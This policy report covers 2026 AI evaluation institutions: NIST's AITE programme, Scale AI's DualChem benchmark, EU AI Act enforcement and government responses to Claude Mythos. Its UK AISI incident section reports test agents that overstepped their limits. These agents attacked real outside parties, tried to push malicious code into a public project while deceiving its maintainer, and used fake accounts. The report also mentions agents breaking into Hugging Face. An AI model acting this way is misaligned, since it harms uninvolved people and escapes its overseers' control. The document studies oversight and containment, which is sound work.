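On 27 July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data their developers have not seen. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory runs it, separately from the security evaluations run by CAISI, another part of NIST.

NIST (2026) designed the programme around two kinds of volunteer. A data provider, such as a laboratory, supplies a task and an original dataset that is unavailable elsewhere. A model provider submits a model. NIST runs every model on the same data with the same scoring, and publishes the results on a leaderboard with their margins of uncertainty. The data provider learns which model does its work best without running a test itself, and the model provider sees how its model compares with rivals. NIST treats the data and models as controlled unclassified information, which is government information that is not secret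 but has restrictions on sharing.

The programme started with three image-analysis tests, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases but says the timing depends on its capacity and on how many people take part. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

Exclusive test data prevent leakage only while they stay private. If a model runs on its developer's computers, the testers must send the questions there and trust the company not to keep them. Repeated testing can also inflate scores, even if nobody sees the questions. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model and advertises the best result. If each score has an independent standard error of two points, the best will on average be about three points too high. NIST could limit this by restricting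 resubmissions or by using fresh data for the final score. Private data don't prevent saturation, so the programme will still need a steady supply of harder tasks.

### A chemistry test written by a contractor

In October 2026 the data and testing company Scale AI published DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISSI. They had announced the partnership in February 2025 as a type of research agreement that lets the US government work with a company. Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry.

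DualChem has 600 questions on dual-use chemistry, where the same knowledge could help make a medicine or a poison. The questions cover subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts wrote them, reviewers with doctorates checked them, and Scale keeps them private. Many earlier tests asked openly harmful questions or checked whether a model could recall dangerous facts. *SciHazard* (2026), which introduces another test of scientific risk, makes a similar criticism of those earlier tests.

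Scale tested about 30 models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67 per cent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. With 600 questions, the margin of error on that top score is only about four points, and the best models still miss about a third of the questions. So the test should remain useful for some time, unless chemistry scores jump as hacking scores did.

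The models' judgements of a question's seriousness often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even questions they identified as dual-use. Answering such questions is not necessarily a failure, since most people who ask about making a chemical have a legitimate reason. More worryingly, the models were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, which suggests that their safeguards did not account for risk and benefit in the way Scale's researchers expected.

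Scale also wanted to know how much a model could help a novice. Accuracy scores do not measure this uplift, so finding out would take a trial with real novices.

The arrangement makes sense for a government short of staff, because Scale can produce good questions in large numbers and officials know which dangers matter. But Scale has commercial interests in the results. Its policy head told FedScoop that the company could "easily go build this over and over again" in other fields, so it gains if officials conclude that they need more tests. Scale has also sold training data to AI developers, and Meta, which builds its own models, bought 49 per cent of the company in 2025. These interests don't show that DualChem is biased, but they do mean that the government should be able to check the test without relying on Scale.

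CAISSI should keep its own copy of the questions, have outside chemists review a random sample, and rerun the tests on some of the models itself. The contract should also bar Scale from selling developers training material based on the questions, and require it to disclose which of the tested companies are its customers.

Britain relies on contractors too. The security company SpecterOps helped build the Zero Energy cyber range, but UK AISI itself ran the models on it and published its defects, and the NCSC helped review the design. This division of work is better than letting the company that wrote a test also produce the headline results. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a page where SpecterOps sells similar products, carries a message of thanks from UK AISI. The message was less wise, because it lets the company use the institute's reputation to sell to others.

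### When UK AISI's own test went wrong

In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations on the internet. It had tested seven models in 122 runs across two cyber ranges. In ten of those runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the task, according to its *Incident Report*. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

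In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and to deceive the person responsible for approving it, who refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

The figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. That is a poor estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and used things that an earlier agent had left behind.

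The agents reached the internet without breaking out of their test environment, because the institute had deliberately given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone, because the institute had not thought it necessary.

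The software developer Willison (2026) wrote that, with open internet access and no filters, the attacks were "entirely unsurprising". The institute said it had not expected behaviour of this severity. Both may be right, since a risk that was acceptable with weaker models had become unacceptable with stronger ones. The institute's safety precautions had gone out of date, much as its tests had, and it admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough.

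### What an evaluation body owes everyone else

An evaluation body that works with unprotected models should contain them at least as carefully as it expects developers to. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access, and it has added monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. Such monitoring would have helped in July, when the unsanctioned activity began on the 25th but general security checks flagged it only on the 28th. The institute then stopped every run within an hour. It also promised to check that each task can be solved within the rules. A named official should be responsible for each of these precautions, approve any exceptions to it, and review it whenever a stronger model arrives.

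Tighter containment makes tests less realistic. An agent without internet access may lack tools a real attacker would have, and an agent on an imitation internet may notice that it is fake. The institute and Anthropic ran into this problem when they studied the July incident further. When Anthropic replayed the original transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack again in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. But the two organisations disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Even so, evaluators should accept the loss of realism, because the strangers the agents contacted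 had never agreed to take part in an experiment.

The institute handled disclosure fairly well. Before publishing, it told GitHub, the website where most of the activity took place, and worked with the company to notify users. It made the incident public by 5 August, about a week after discovering it, and gave both the total number of runs and the number of bad ones. But it appears to have decided for itself what to disclose and when. In October the American AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and a British minister promised procedures for incidents involving AI agents. Rules like these should cover government testers too. The testing body should immediately tell the developer, the national cyber agency and anyone whose systems an agent has touched. It can delay the public account until they have fixed any weakness the account would reveal,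 but it should have to publish by a fixed deadline.

Requiring a public report of every minor fault might discourage testers from looking for faults. A reasonable threshold for public reporting would be any unauthorised contact with a person or system outside the test.

An outside reviewer should also investigate. UK AISI planned an independent review by METR, but in August the two were still discussing its scope. METR's earlier investigation at OpenAI shows why scope matters, because OpenAI limited it to one week of a two-month incident. A reviewer of a government body should be able to choose which runs to examine and to publish its conclusions without permission.

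AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made the three changes it had promised and could resume most of its work. The NCSC had helped with the changes, so it knows them well but can't judge them independently. After a serious incident, a reviewer who had no part in the repairs should have to agree before the riskiest tests restart.

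## The EU's power to demand, test and restrict, 2025–2026

UK AISI and CAISI can test a model only if its developer agrees or has released the model's files. The EU's AI Office can order a developer to hand over a model, and the European Commission can fine one that refuses. These powers come from the AI Act, which has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest rules apply to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". Their developers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm from causes such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over a model.

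Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that year the AI Office collected information from developers and discussed their safety practices with them, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission still calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where they are not enough.

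### From an alert to a fine

Five articles of the Act govern how a suspicion about a model can lead to a penalty. Article 90 covers alerts from a panel of scientists, Article 91 requests for information, Article 92 evaluations, Article 93 measures such as withdrawing a model, and Article 101 fines. The Board in the table is the European AI Board, which represents the member states.

| Step | Who decides | What triggers it | The developer's rights |
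|---|---|---|---|
| Alert (90) | Scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None at this stage |
| Request for information (91) | Commission | A need to check compliance, or a reasoned request from the panel | To know the legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Evaluation (92) | AI Office, after consulting the Board | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | To know the reasons and deadline, and to object to an outside expert |
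| Measures (93) | Commission | "Where necessary and appropriate" | To offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
| Fine (101) | Commission | An intentional or negligent breach, including refusal of information or access | To see the preliminary findings, reply to them, and go to the EU's Court of Justice |

The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can request information without an alert, and it can fine a company for withholding information without testing the model. But it can ask a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Article 93 sets no such condition for restricting or withdrawing a model, though these steps are more drastic. The Commission would probably still test first, since a company could argue in court that a recall without evidence was neither necessary nor appropriate.

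A simple majority of all the panel's members must vote for an alert, according to SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. The panel has 60 members, so an alert needs 31 votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. That is a high threshold for an urgent warning, but the AI Office can investigate a systemic risk without an alert.

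The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, though losing the European market might cost it more. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam predicted that corrective orders would outnumber large fines in the first year, and that an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine.

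### What a developer has to hand over

The Act mentions access through an API (a connection that lets testers' software send requests to the model) and access to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, also lets the European Commission demand the model's weights, access to the computers that run it, and the ability to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have.

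The Commission can order a developer to switch off logging during an evaluation. British officials, who failed to get model weights in 2023, had to negotiate a promise that companies would not log the tests. The Commission can also set minimum speeds and capacity for the connection so that testers can make enough attempts. The developer may not impose constraints that "materially impede" the evaluation. That wording probably lets the Commission insist on a version of the model without safeguards, but no court has ruled on it.

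The regulation also contains the EU's nearest equivalent to a veto over release. In an urgent case, before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission can order interim measures that keep a model off the market. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. Unlike under preclearance, a developer doesn't need permission to launch, and the Commission has to justify stopping a release.

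A company might also challenge the legal basis of such an order. The Commission adopted the regulation under two provisions of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings on fines. Neither mentions interim measures. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model and that the regulation only speeds this up.

### Does the Act cover unreleased models?

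A larger uncertainty is when the Commission's powers begin. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported in October 2026 that some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market. The official gave the example of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them that summer.

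If that is the Commission's settled view, the AI Office cannot compel access to a model before its release. Pre-deployment evaluation in Europe would depend on the developer's consent, as it does in Britain. Developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so the AI Office might know about a model and still have to wait for its launch. The delay may be tolerable if the model runs on its developer's computers, because the Commission can order the developer to withdraw it. It is much more serious for an open-weight model, because a withdrawal order would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

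The official's answer also seems inconsistent with the interim measures, which include "preventing" a model from reaching the market. The Commission may have meant models that are on sale elsewhere but not yet in Europe. Developers and testers would benefit if it explained which unreleased models it thinks its powers cover.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, so he is more likely to have seen the letters, but he also has an interest in persuading developers that they need representation.

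By his account, each letter was titled "Simple request for information". The title makes the letters sound optional because, as Mondaq explains, companies can decline to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, meaning a product built on a model. But companies must answer requests under Article 91, which covers the models themselves, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't comply.

In one set of letters, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor their models after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but krone.at's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* reported that the Commission had questioned all the large developers about safety, including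 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The AI Office then turned to particular incidents, including the Hugging Face break-in and one in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. Commission officials had said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic told them about their incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). By October the AI Office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were not enough, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

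On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. Some of the questions came from the scientific panel, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026).

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained the need for them in an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said that the companies had filed the incident reports required by law, but that her officials lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Companies cannot report incidents they have not noticed, so the AI Office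 may need to check how well developers monitor their agents as well as read their reports.

It has other sources of information. In August it opened an anonymous inbox where engineers, contractors and other insiders can report a developer, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's developer. These channels are more likely to reveal problems a company is hiding than problems it has missed.

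By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, fined a developer or restricted a release. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations could follow.

### Who would do the testing

Agence Europe reported that the AI Office had about 140 staff in 2026, including 40 who worked on AI safety. UK AISI has more than 100 technical researchers. The comparison is rough, because some of the 40 may be lawyers or policy officials and the AI Office can call on the EU's cybersecurity agency. But those 40 also have to do work that UK AISI does not, such as reading compliance documents and preparing cases that can withstand a legal challenge.

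The scientific panel is supposed to supply some of the missing expertise. The Commission appointed its 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. The panel's page on the Commission website lists experts in fields such as model testing, cyberattacks and measuring computing power, most of whom work in universities. The Commission allowed at most three members from any one country but did not restrict membership to the EU, so the panel includes Americans, Canadians and Britons.

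Panel members keep their other jobs. If each gave the AI Office two days a month, the panel would provide 1,440 days of work a year, roughly as much as six and a half full-time employees. That could be very useful for designing a test or judging a strange result, but it is not much for running tests, which can take weeks of continuous work by people who know the software well.

Members must also be independent of every AI developer. This avoids the conflicts of interest that affect the British institute, but it excludes anyone who currently works at the companies building the newest models. Members can have worked there before, though their knowledge will become less current during their terms, and two years is a long time in this field. How current the panel's knowledge stays therefore depends partly on how often the Commission replaces members.

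The Commission can also hire outside experts to test a model. It can choose them from the panel, from a standing list or through its usual contracting procedures. Before appointing anyone, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. These ties don't automatically exclude an expert. That flexibility is sensible, because many of the organisations with recent experience of testing frontier models got it by working for the companies. Excluding them all would leave the Commission with testers who had rarely seen such a model. The Commission would do better to accept some past contracts, exclude anyone who has recently worked for the developer under investigation, and publish the reasons for each choice.

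The panel's work has started slowly. At its meeting on 23 November, almost six months after its appointment, it was still deciding the scope of its first projects on evaluations, cyberattacks and other risks. The length of hacking tasks that models can complete more than doubles in that time, at the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026. But the AI Office has appointed a panel member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser to support its own testing.

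### What the public can see

Developers must publish a summary of the content they used to train a model. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), they must also keep technical documents for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. The Act does not require them to publish these documents. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists technical documentation and model reports among the documents the AI Office can demand, and calls this power the foundation of the Office's enforcement. Outsiders may therefore see less of a company's safety evidence than the regulator does, unless the company chooses to publish it.

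The Act's confidentiality rule, Article 78, covers information that officials obtain while enforcing the Act, and outside experts must follow the rule too. Under the July regulation, the Commission may not disclose business secrets or other confidential information from documents it gathers for proceedings. It can require a company to justify each claim of secrecy and supply a redacted version. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as public. It can also release information over a company's objections if there is an "overriding interest" in disclosure. The company gets a week to object and at least another week after a decision against it.

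The Commission could therefore make a good deal public, but none of the five articles on alerts, tests and penalties requires it to publish an alert or a test result. Even when it fines a company, it need only inform the Board, "as appropriate". A company facing a fine has access to far more than the public does. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the Commission's evidence without redactions so that they can contest it, while the company itself sees an edited version.

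The Commission publishes the panel members' names, biographies and declarations of interest. By contrast, the British government withheld the name of one of UK AISI's technical staff, but the institute regularly publishes test results. Those results are more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a model, while the Commission's disclosures are more useful for judging the testers. The Commission could copy UK AISI by publishing a short summary of every evaluation, with the version tested, the methods and the main finding, and withholding only details that would help an attacker or reveal a real trade secret.

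### The case for legal powers, and the case against

The best evidence for giving the Commission legal powers comes from the months before those powers took effect. In May 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no agreement on access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A spokesman could not say whether access was likely. Since August, the Commission has been able to set a deadline for access to any model the Act covers and to fine a developer that misses it.

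The same episode also shows that legal power can matter little in getting access to a model, since UK AISI had already tested Mythos without any power to demand it. Anthropic may have agreed because it valued the institute's skill or their long relationship, and the AI Office's legal powers cannot make a company value its opinion.

The information requests are only weak evidence of whether legal powers get the Commission more information than voluntary cooperation does. Companies answered the first requests, but OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents before it could compel them to. The answers to the November questions will be a better test, because they could reveal incidents that the companies had not reported before.

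There is no evidence so far that the Act has slowed the release of useful models. The Commission has not publicly restricted anything, and the Act has no waiting period. Unlike a drug company awaiting approval, a developer can launch in Europe while the AI Office is still reading its documents. The Act could cause delay indirectly, if companies spend longer preparing or launch elsewhere first, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from an ordinary commercial decision. Some delay may also be worthwhile if it allows more testing, since Virkkunen complained in October that companies were not spending enough time and resources on it.

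The worry about capacity is better founded. About eleven weeks after sending the first requests, the AI Office was still analysing the replies. That is not unreasonable for a small staff dealing with dozens of companies, but finding a dangerous ability in a model is harder than reading replies. It takes skilled elicitation, which the AI Office has yet to show in public that it can do. Developers who doubt its testers' skill have less reason to fear an evaluation, however much access the law provides. The Commission could start by ordering full access to one model already on the European market and publishing what its testers did.

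## How findings about Claude Mythos reached governments, April–May 2026

UK AISI had no legal right to test Claude Mythos Preview, but according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, it was the only organisation outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could fix their software before other models reached the same level. Willison wrote that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026).

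The institute had published its own results by 14 April, when *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discussed them. For up to a week after the announcement on 7 April, most officials had only Anthropic's claims about what the model could do. After that, they also had results from a government's test. Publishing within a week was fast, but the testing probably began before the announcement, because the institute later described it as pre-deployment testing. The institute did not say how long its staff had to test the model.

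### What the institute found

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved expert-level hacking puzzles 73 per cent of the time. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company that the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. It finished in three of ten attempts.

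Three successes in ten attempts leave the true success rate very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 7 to 65 per cent. The average number of steps completed is better evidence of progress because it includes steps completed in failed attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

The institute concluded that the model could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had been given access to the network. The testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated company had no security staff or defensive software and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. The model failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so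 the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment.

The institute advised organisations to take long-established security measures: install security updates, control who has access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also pointed them to Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certification scheme.

In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That rise could easily be due to chance (an exact test gives a p-value of 0.37). But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in three of ten attempts.

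The two versions caused some confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies the stronger version as the one Glasswing partners received on 7 April. If this is correct, the institute's first report and every official warning that relied on it described a weaker model than the one companies were already using. Testers can ask whether partners are getting the version being tested and put the answer in the first paragraph of their report.

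Epoch AI also distinguished between finding a flaw in software and building an attack that exploits it, two abilities that many commentators had merged. On an index of about 15 hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, the stronger Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to 13 months. Partners reported many more flaws than usual that spring, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

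### Who acted before the report

Some of the most dramatic reactions came too early for the institute's report to have caused them. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, summoned the heads of large banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the White House adviser Kevin Hassett had confirmed the meeting on television. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with American officials, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell called the meeting "undoubtedly a reflection" of those discussions. This is plausible, but it is the firm's inference.

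British regulators were also holding urgent talks with the NCSC and large financial institutions by 12 April, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*. A day later, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Set to Discuss Anthropic's Mythos With Banks* (2026) reported that the model was on the agenda of the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), where the Bank of England and the industry plan for disruption. On 14 April the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said that central banks had to understand the model quickly, and referred to what "Anthropic may have found", as quoted in Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026).

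The institute may have briefed some of these British officials before it published anything, so the dates do not prove that they acted without its results. The dates do show that a developer's announcement was enough to get finance officials to meet, so an evaluation body's report has to add something the announcement did not provide.

### Who cited it

The influence on ministers was clearest in *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), an open letter of 15 April to business leaders from Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister. They used the institute's test as their main evidence that the danger had grown. They asked companies to discuss cyber risk at board level, get a Cyber Essentials certificate and sign up for the NCSC's free warning service. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, made a similar appeal in a letter in the Financial Times, and techUK's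 *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) noted that the two letters coincided.

Six days later the communications regulator, Ofcom, wrote to the operators of essential services. The letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026), cited both the institute's report and the ministers' letter. Black told the operators to assess the risk from advanced models and act on it "in line with your security duties", and said Ofcom would contact them to check progress. Her letter had more force than the ministers' because the operators already had security duties and Ofcom planned to follow up.

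The institute's influence on the financial authorities is harder to trace. CMORG met on 22 April and declared the industry "prepared", according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). The institute had published only about a week earlier, and the group had yet to issue guidance on the subject. On 15 May the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement telling firms to repair flaws faster and watch their suppliers. They did not name the institute. It had taken part in a CMORG discussion that month, so its work may well have shaped the statement, but this is not documented.

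The institute's influence was explicit by July, when Bailey (2026) cited its tests in a letter to a parliamentary committee and thanked it for its expertise. He also described changes the Bank was considering. Financial firms might have to be able to rebuild a critical system from bare hardware, or keep a stand-in service that could run at a minimum level. Stress tests might assume that several firms fail at once.

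Those would change what firms must do, whereas the warnings of April and May mostly repeated old advice with more urgency. The ministers told businesses to take the same steps they would take against ordinary attacks, and the financial authorities said their statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations". The urgency has some value because many firms had neglected the old advice, but it is a modest result from a very sophisticated test.

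The AI Security Institute's influence abroad is harder to document. In June the NCSC and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that the threat from such models was months away, not years. The trade body UK Finance (2026) found the warning consistent with the institute's evidence, but this doesn't show that the evidence prompted it. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, said that the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had prompted "international warnings". That credits the models' abilities more than the institute's measurement of them. Foreign financial regulators were to get their information more directly, from the company that sold the model. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), Anthropic agreed at Bailey's request to brief members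 of the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators from many countries meet.

### How the finding changed on the way

Kendall and Jarvis wrote that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed. Black, describing the same test, wrote that it was "incrementally more capable", and then called this "a clear escalation". The institute's own phrase was "a step up", which is consistent with either description.

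The ministers also wrote that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months. The institute's April report gave no doubling time, so the figure probably came from an internal briefing, and outsiders could not check it until the institute published its estimate of 4.7 months in May. The ministers may have had a newer estimate, and the difference between the two figures is small compared with the uncertainty in either. The bigger problem was that the ministers did not say what was doubling, which was the length of hacking task that a model can complete. A business leader could easily take the statement to mean twice as many successful attacks every four months.

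The ministers also did not mention that the simulated company had no defenders. The omission made the threat sound worse, but it weakened their argument that companies should buy basic protection. The institute had shown that the model could beat a network without such protection, and a manager who instead believes that Mythos can break into anything has less reason to get a certificate.

The joint statement of 15 May went further than the institute had, saying that the models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve", at higher speed and lower cost. The version in the institute's April report had failed seven of its ten attempts on an undefended network, though advantages in speed and cost are plausible on some tasks. CEPA later wrote that the institute had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". The institute had not tested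 secure infrastructure, and the version it first reported on had failed its one industrial simulation.

Bailey, by contrast, kept the limitation, telling the committee that success in a simulation did not on its own show that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets. According to UK Finance, the Bank's Financial Stability Report, published the same week, contained the same caveat. Bank staff had almost three months and a long document to put it in, while the ministers had days and a short letter. UK AISI could reduce the problem by drafting two sentences for ministers to use word for word, one with the result and one with its main limitation.

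### The American agreements and TRAINS

On 5 May 2026 the American centre, CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that the centre will test models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none.

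OpenAI and Anthropic had signed their agreements in 2024, and a spokesperson said both now had updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI therefore had voluntary arrangements with five of the largest American developers.

NIST attributed the agreements' new terms to the commerce secretary's directives and the AI Action Plan, both from 2025, and did not mention Mythos. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* presents the agreements as a response to Mythos and part of an abrupt change of policy. The timing fits, since Anthropic had announced the model four weeks before the agreements, and Axios also described a sharp change in the White House's approach. Mythos may have sped up the negotiations without having started them.

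The same article wrongly describes the interagency group that would take part in the tests as new. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced the group, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, on 20 November 2024, a day after the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testing centre chairs it. The founding members were the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it included people from more than ten agencies.

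The members lend experts and equipment, design tests and carry out joint risk assessments. If a new model gave unusually good answers about making a nerve agent, CAISI's staff would know how to draw out the model's best performance, and a chemist at a weapons laboratory could judge whether the answers would work. The 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified environments. That could remove a restriction British testers accepted in 2023, when they promised not to type secrets into models running on a company's computers.

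A group like this gets a finding to security officials without a press release or a minister's summary. But those officials also have the most reason to keep it secret. An intelligence agency could exploit an unknown flaw in a foreign government's software, while a cyber defence agency would see it as a danger, and TRAINS includes both kinds of agency. NIST said that evaluators across the government "regularly provide feedback" through the group, but did not say who settles disagreements between them or who has to act on the result.

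### Comparing the routes

Both governments used several routes at once. The table compares the main ones, using speeds from the Mythos case where they are known.

| Route | Speed | Audience | Main risk of distortion | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public report | About a week after the announcement | Anyone | Readers repeat the result without its limits | No |
| Confidential briefing to ministers | Hours or days | A few ministers and officials | Nobody outside can check what ministers repeat | Not in public |
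| Interagency group | Undisclosed | Experts and officials in the member agencies | Each agency reads the result in the light of its own mission | Not in public |
| Evidence to a legislature | Two weeks for Bailey's letter | Legislators, then the public | Witnesses defend their own record | In practice, yes |
| Notice to the developer | Possible before release | The developer's staff | The developer judges its own product | Not under a voluntary agreement |
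| International synthesis | Months or years | Many governments | The text is out of date, or consensus has blunted it | No |

Unlike the other routes, a public report can be used by people the testers would never have thought to brief. The writer Drew Breunig noticed that Mythos Preview kept doing better as the institute spent more on each attempt. As Willison explained, this implies that defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. That advice is more specific than anything in the ministers' letter, and it came from a reader with no official role.

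Telling the developer is the only route that can remove a danger before the public is exposed to it. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release, according to CEPA. Outsiders cannot independently confirm the fixes. This route mattered less for the release of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had announced the restrictions before UK AISI reported publicly.

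Finding a flaw is also much quicker than getting it fixed. By late May Anthropic claimed to have identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software. According to UK Finance, it had disclosed 1,596 of them, about 7 per cent, across 281 projects. Many of the rest may be false alarms, but somebody has to check them. Bailey warned that the rush of repairs could itself cause failures, since banks would have to change their systems faster and with less testing.

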